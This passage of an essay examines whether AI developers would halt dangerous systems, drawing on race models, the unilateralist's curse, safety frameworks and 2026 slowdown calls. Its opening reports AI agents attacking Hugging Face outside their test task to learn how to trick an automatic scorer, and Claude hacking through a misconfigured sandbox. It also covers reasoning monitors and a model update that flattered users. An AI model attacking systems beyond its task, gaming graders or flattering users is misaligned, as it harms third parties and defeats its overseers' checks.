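LeCun blames the incidents on leaky sandboxes and poor human oversight. Much of the evidence supports him, because it points to engineering mistakes that better engineers could have avoided. OpenAI had software to monitor its agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and surrounding software from its public product could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's four hacking cases happened because a misconfigured test gave Claude internet access while telling it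 that it had none.

His explanation fits AISI's case less well, because no agent escaped from a sandbox there. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do at full strength. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. Gradual progress may even encourage this mistake, because when each model is only somewhat better than the last, there is no obvious time to change the rules. The agents' unsanctioned actions began four days after OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own breach.

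LeCun could fairly blame this on poor oversight too, but that explanation fits nearly any accident and gives no reason to expect better oversight next time.

He also told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them, which is at best half right. OpenAI had asked its agents to solve hacking problems in a test, not to attack another company. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. Some agents then declined to take part, while others went ahead.

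METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident independently, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. According to Forlini, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to get past.

If that counts as doing what they were asked, then Russell's coffee robot is also doing what it was asked when it switches off the human. LeCun told Russell that people would have to design an existential threat explicitly. The attack on Hugging Face was nowhere near an existential threat, but it is a small example of an ordinary goal leading to serious harm that nobody intended.

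The aftermath is better evidence for LeCun. People noticed the incidents and stopped the agents, and no catastrophe followed. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring. The companies learned by repair, as LeCun predicted, on systems too weak to do irreparable damage.

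However, the developers did not discover all of these problems on their own. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI went public. AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. The precautions LeCun relies on had failed at two of the leading companies, one of which, OpenAI, had tested and validated its sandbox beforehand. The 30-minute rule should help, but the 30 minutes start only when an alert reaches someone, which took eight days in July.

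## Whether developers who saw the danger would all stop

If the alert arrives in time and the developer understands it, LeCun told The Hub, "we" would stop. His critics ask who "we" are. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, objects that "humanity is not a single mind but billions of them", spread over many companies and countries that want different things. He concedes that if everyone could coordinate perfectly, people could refuse any experiment with a real chance of producing an uncontrollable AI, and they wouldn't strictly need to solve alignment. But he sees companies and countries racing each other instead.

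Tegmark told The Hub that companies that don't replace their workers with AI lose to companies that do, and that armies without AI generals lose to armies that have them.

His comparison of AI companies with the drug makers of the 1950s simplifies the history, because American law had required evidence that new drugs were safe since 1938. But thalidomide, which Bengio cites, supports his point fairly well. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In the United States, a regulator outside the company could block the drug. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence and never approved it.

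Bengio thinks even well-meaning developers might not stop. The risks of future AI are so uncertain, he writes, that a team can easily convince itself it will find a good enough solution.

### A race in which everyone knows the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams competing to build the first powerful AI would give up to win. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

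A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Now let every team know every other team's capability, and let the leader be ahead of the next team by d. To overtake a leader with safety s, the rival has to cut its own safety to just under s − d, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the rival can expect (1 − e)s. So the rival overtakes only if

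s − d > (1 − e)s, or more simply s > d/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking the rival, so it chooses s = d/e, or total safety if d is at least e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth about 0.3 to the rival, compared with 0.1 if it let the leader win. Halving the enmity to 0.4 lets the leader raise its safety level to 0.5.

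All of these teams understand the danger correctly. The leading team knowingly takes a 75% risk of disaster because otherwise another team would win with even fewer precautions.

Adding teams raises the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and e, the formulas in the paper give an average risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowing about the competition also raises the risk, since the figures fall to 50% and 80% if teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Real AI companies advertise their test scores, so they are closer to the riskier case, where teams know each other's capabilities.

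The model supports LeCun's argument when the leader is far ahead or the teams don't much mind losing. He could fairly say that enmity must be tiny if the disaster is human extinction. It is hard to imagine an executive who thinks a competitor's success would be 80% as bad as everyone dying, including the executive's own children. With enmity of 0.05, a lead of 0.05 is enough for total safety. With a lead of only 0.01, however, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, so even mild rivalry is dangerous in a very close race.

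LeCun would also reject the assumption that precautions slow a team down, since he thinks safer AI is better AI. The model leaves out laws, agreements between teams and engineers who refuse to take part, so its 75% is not a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the danger, such as building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

### Ten careful developers

Greed and rivalry aren't even necessary. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some step alone, each estimates its value with some random error, and each goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. If the step is in fact harmful, and each of N agents has a probability p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

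1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten careful developers each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous design safe, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The most optimistic developer effectively decides for all ten. "The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the historical example of Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many other people could have done the same but hadn't. He reportedly thought that a few "could do little harm".

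The 40% figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If shared tests made all ten err together, the chance that at least one would build an unsafe system would stay at 5%, but in that case all ten would build one.

Developers can also watch each other. A company that sees nine competitors turn down a design has good reason to doubt its own judgment, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of doubt. In one of their examples, a group of four does best if each member acts only when its estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero.

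They also describe a case in which a whole field stopped. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. This is good evidence for LeCun, although the researchers were mostly academics, and they had to wait months rather than give up a business.

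Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, since much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. The reply is persuasive for most technologies, because the world keeps the mavericks' successes and recovers from their failures, but it offers little reassurance about a failure from which nobody recovers.

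### Models held back and models released

Companies do sometimes hold models back. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early LLM, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full one in November. In June 2023, the month of the Munk Debate, Meta published its research on Voicebox, a system that could imitate a voice from a two-second recording, but withheld the model, citing the risk of misuse.

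LeCun can fairly cite both as examples of developers who saw a danger and did not deploy. But in August 2019, two recent computer science graduates built and published their own copy of the full GPT-2, about ten weeks before OpenAI released the original. This did not matter much, because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. If it had been dangerous, OpenAI's caution would have delayed public access to such a model by only a few months.

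In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, despite doubts about it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the launch and admitted that releasing it had been "the wrong call".

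The testers' warning was vague, and OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it was hardly ignoring a known catastrophe. It also fixed the problem quickly and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when the numbers look good, as LeCun would expect. The users' approval fits his argument less well. He told The Hub that people won't want dangerous machines, but OpenAI released a harmful model partly because users liked it. OpenAI thinks that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped cause the flattery.

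### Promises to halt

Since 2023 several companies have published safety frameworks that set out which test results require stronger safeguards or a halt. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025 while LeCun was still the company's chief AI scientist, is very close to his claim that developers would stop. In it, Meta said it would not release a model it judged "high" risk unless it could reduce the risk, and would stop developing one it judged "critical".

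Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but set no threshold for an AI escaping human control, which is what LeCun and Tegmark were arguing about. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that rival models already posed might not count. Meta itself judged whether a model met that standard. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had a more explicit exception for competition, under which OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

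In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME more bluntly, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

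Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. LeCun seems to assume a clear result when he says "if it turns out we can't build it to be safe", but Anthropic's results had been ambiguous.

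Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay very capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will wait until it matches them. It does not promise to wait in a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which the race model predicts the fewest precautions.

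Anthropic has since stressed that it may pause whenever it thinks it should. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. That leaves the decision to whoever is running the company under pressure at the time, which a commitment in advance is supposed to avoid.

Still, Anthropic changed a promise rather than carrying on with a model it had found too dangerous, and according to the policy, the situation that worries the company had not yet arisen. Anthropic also says that the old version led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. So the frameworks have made developers more careful, but there is much less evidence that they would make one stop while its competitors kept going.

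### The calls to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than "private companies acting alone". Anthropic did not propose to pause by itself because, as Quartz (2026) summarized its reasoning, that would only change who was in the lead. A credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and to check that the others had stopped.

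In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026): "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

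By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had come to believe that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

Then, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind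 publicly agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it took nine hours for the four biggest laboratories to agree.

LeCun's argument gets some support from industry leaders who said they saw a danger coming and asked to slow down before it arrived. But they asked for everyone to slow down, which is different from stopping. Amodei had said publicly that risk prevention was falling behind. If developers stop when they see danger, that should be enough for a company to hold back on its own.

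LeCun's speech in Seoul against these calls is consistent, since he doesn't believe in the danger. But as the founder of an AI company, he is one of the people who would have to agree before "we" could stop. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, because any one participant can spoil a plan that needs everybody. A worldwide slowdown is such a plan if a single holdout can build the dangerous system.

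### Whose interests a slowdown serves

Critics of the July statement accused its signers of regulatory capture, which here means that leading companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. The AI Daily Brief newsletter's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) also lists charges that the signers were naive about China and were asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. LeCun had made the first charge in October 2023, when he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture AI regulation through corporate lobbying.

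The suspicion is reasonable. A company that is ahead has an obvious interest in rules that keep rivals from catching up, and expensive safety rules are easier for a rich company to follow. According to the race model, a rule that shuts out competitors could even lower the risk of disaster, because fewer teams would be racing. But it would also concentrate a great deal of power in the remaining companies, which the model doesn't take into account. None of this settles whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a true warning.

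The charge also somewhat weakens LeCun's own argument. If the heads of the leading companies would exaggerate a danger to protect their market share, it is hard to see why they would give it up because of a real danger. He could answer that their engineers or customers would force them to, but then he would no longer be relying on the developers' own good sense.

Each company could certainly stop by itself. The companies say this would do little good, and the copy of GPT-2 suggests that they have a point. That answer is also very convenient, because every company can give it at once and none of them has to stop.

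### If the good people have better AI

LeCun's reply about bad actors is that the good people will have the more powerful AI. This argument doesn't require everyone to stop. As an example, he told The Hub that social media companies use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. Such a filter is useful even if it misses some posts, but a defence against an AI capable of killing everyone would have to be far more reliable.

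The reply has two weaknesses. Byrnes objects in *Munk AI debate* that a powerful good AI may not exist. The reply also assumes that the threat comes from bad people, but in the unilateralist's curse the developer who goes ahead is well-meaning and may be the best funded.

LeCun's reply that the good people will have the more powerful AI is also in tension with stopping, because they can be sure of having it only if they keep building. Anthropic gave much the same reason for no longer promising to pause alone. LeCun's reply works best if developers stop at a level they know to be safe. They could then run many copies of their safe systems against a rival who had gone one step further. Whether that would be enough depends on how much more powerful that step makes the rival's system. LeCun expects progress to be gradual, so he would presumably say not very much.
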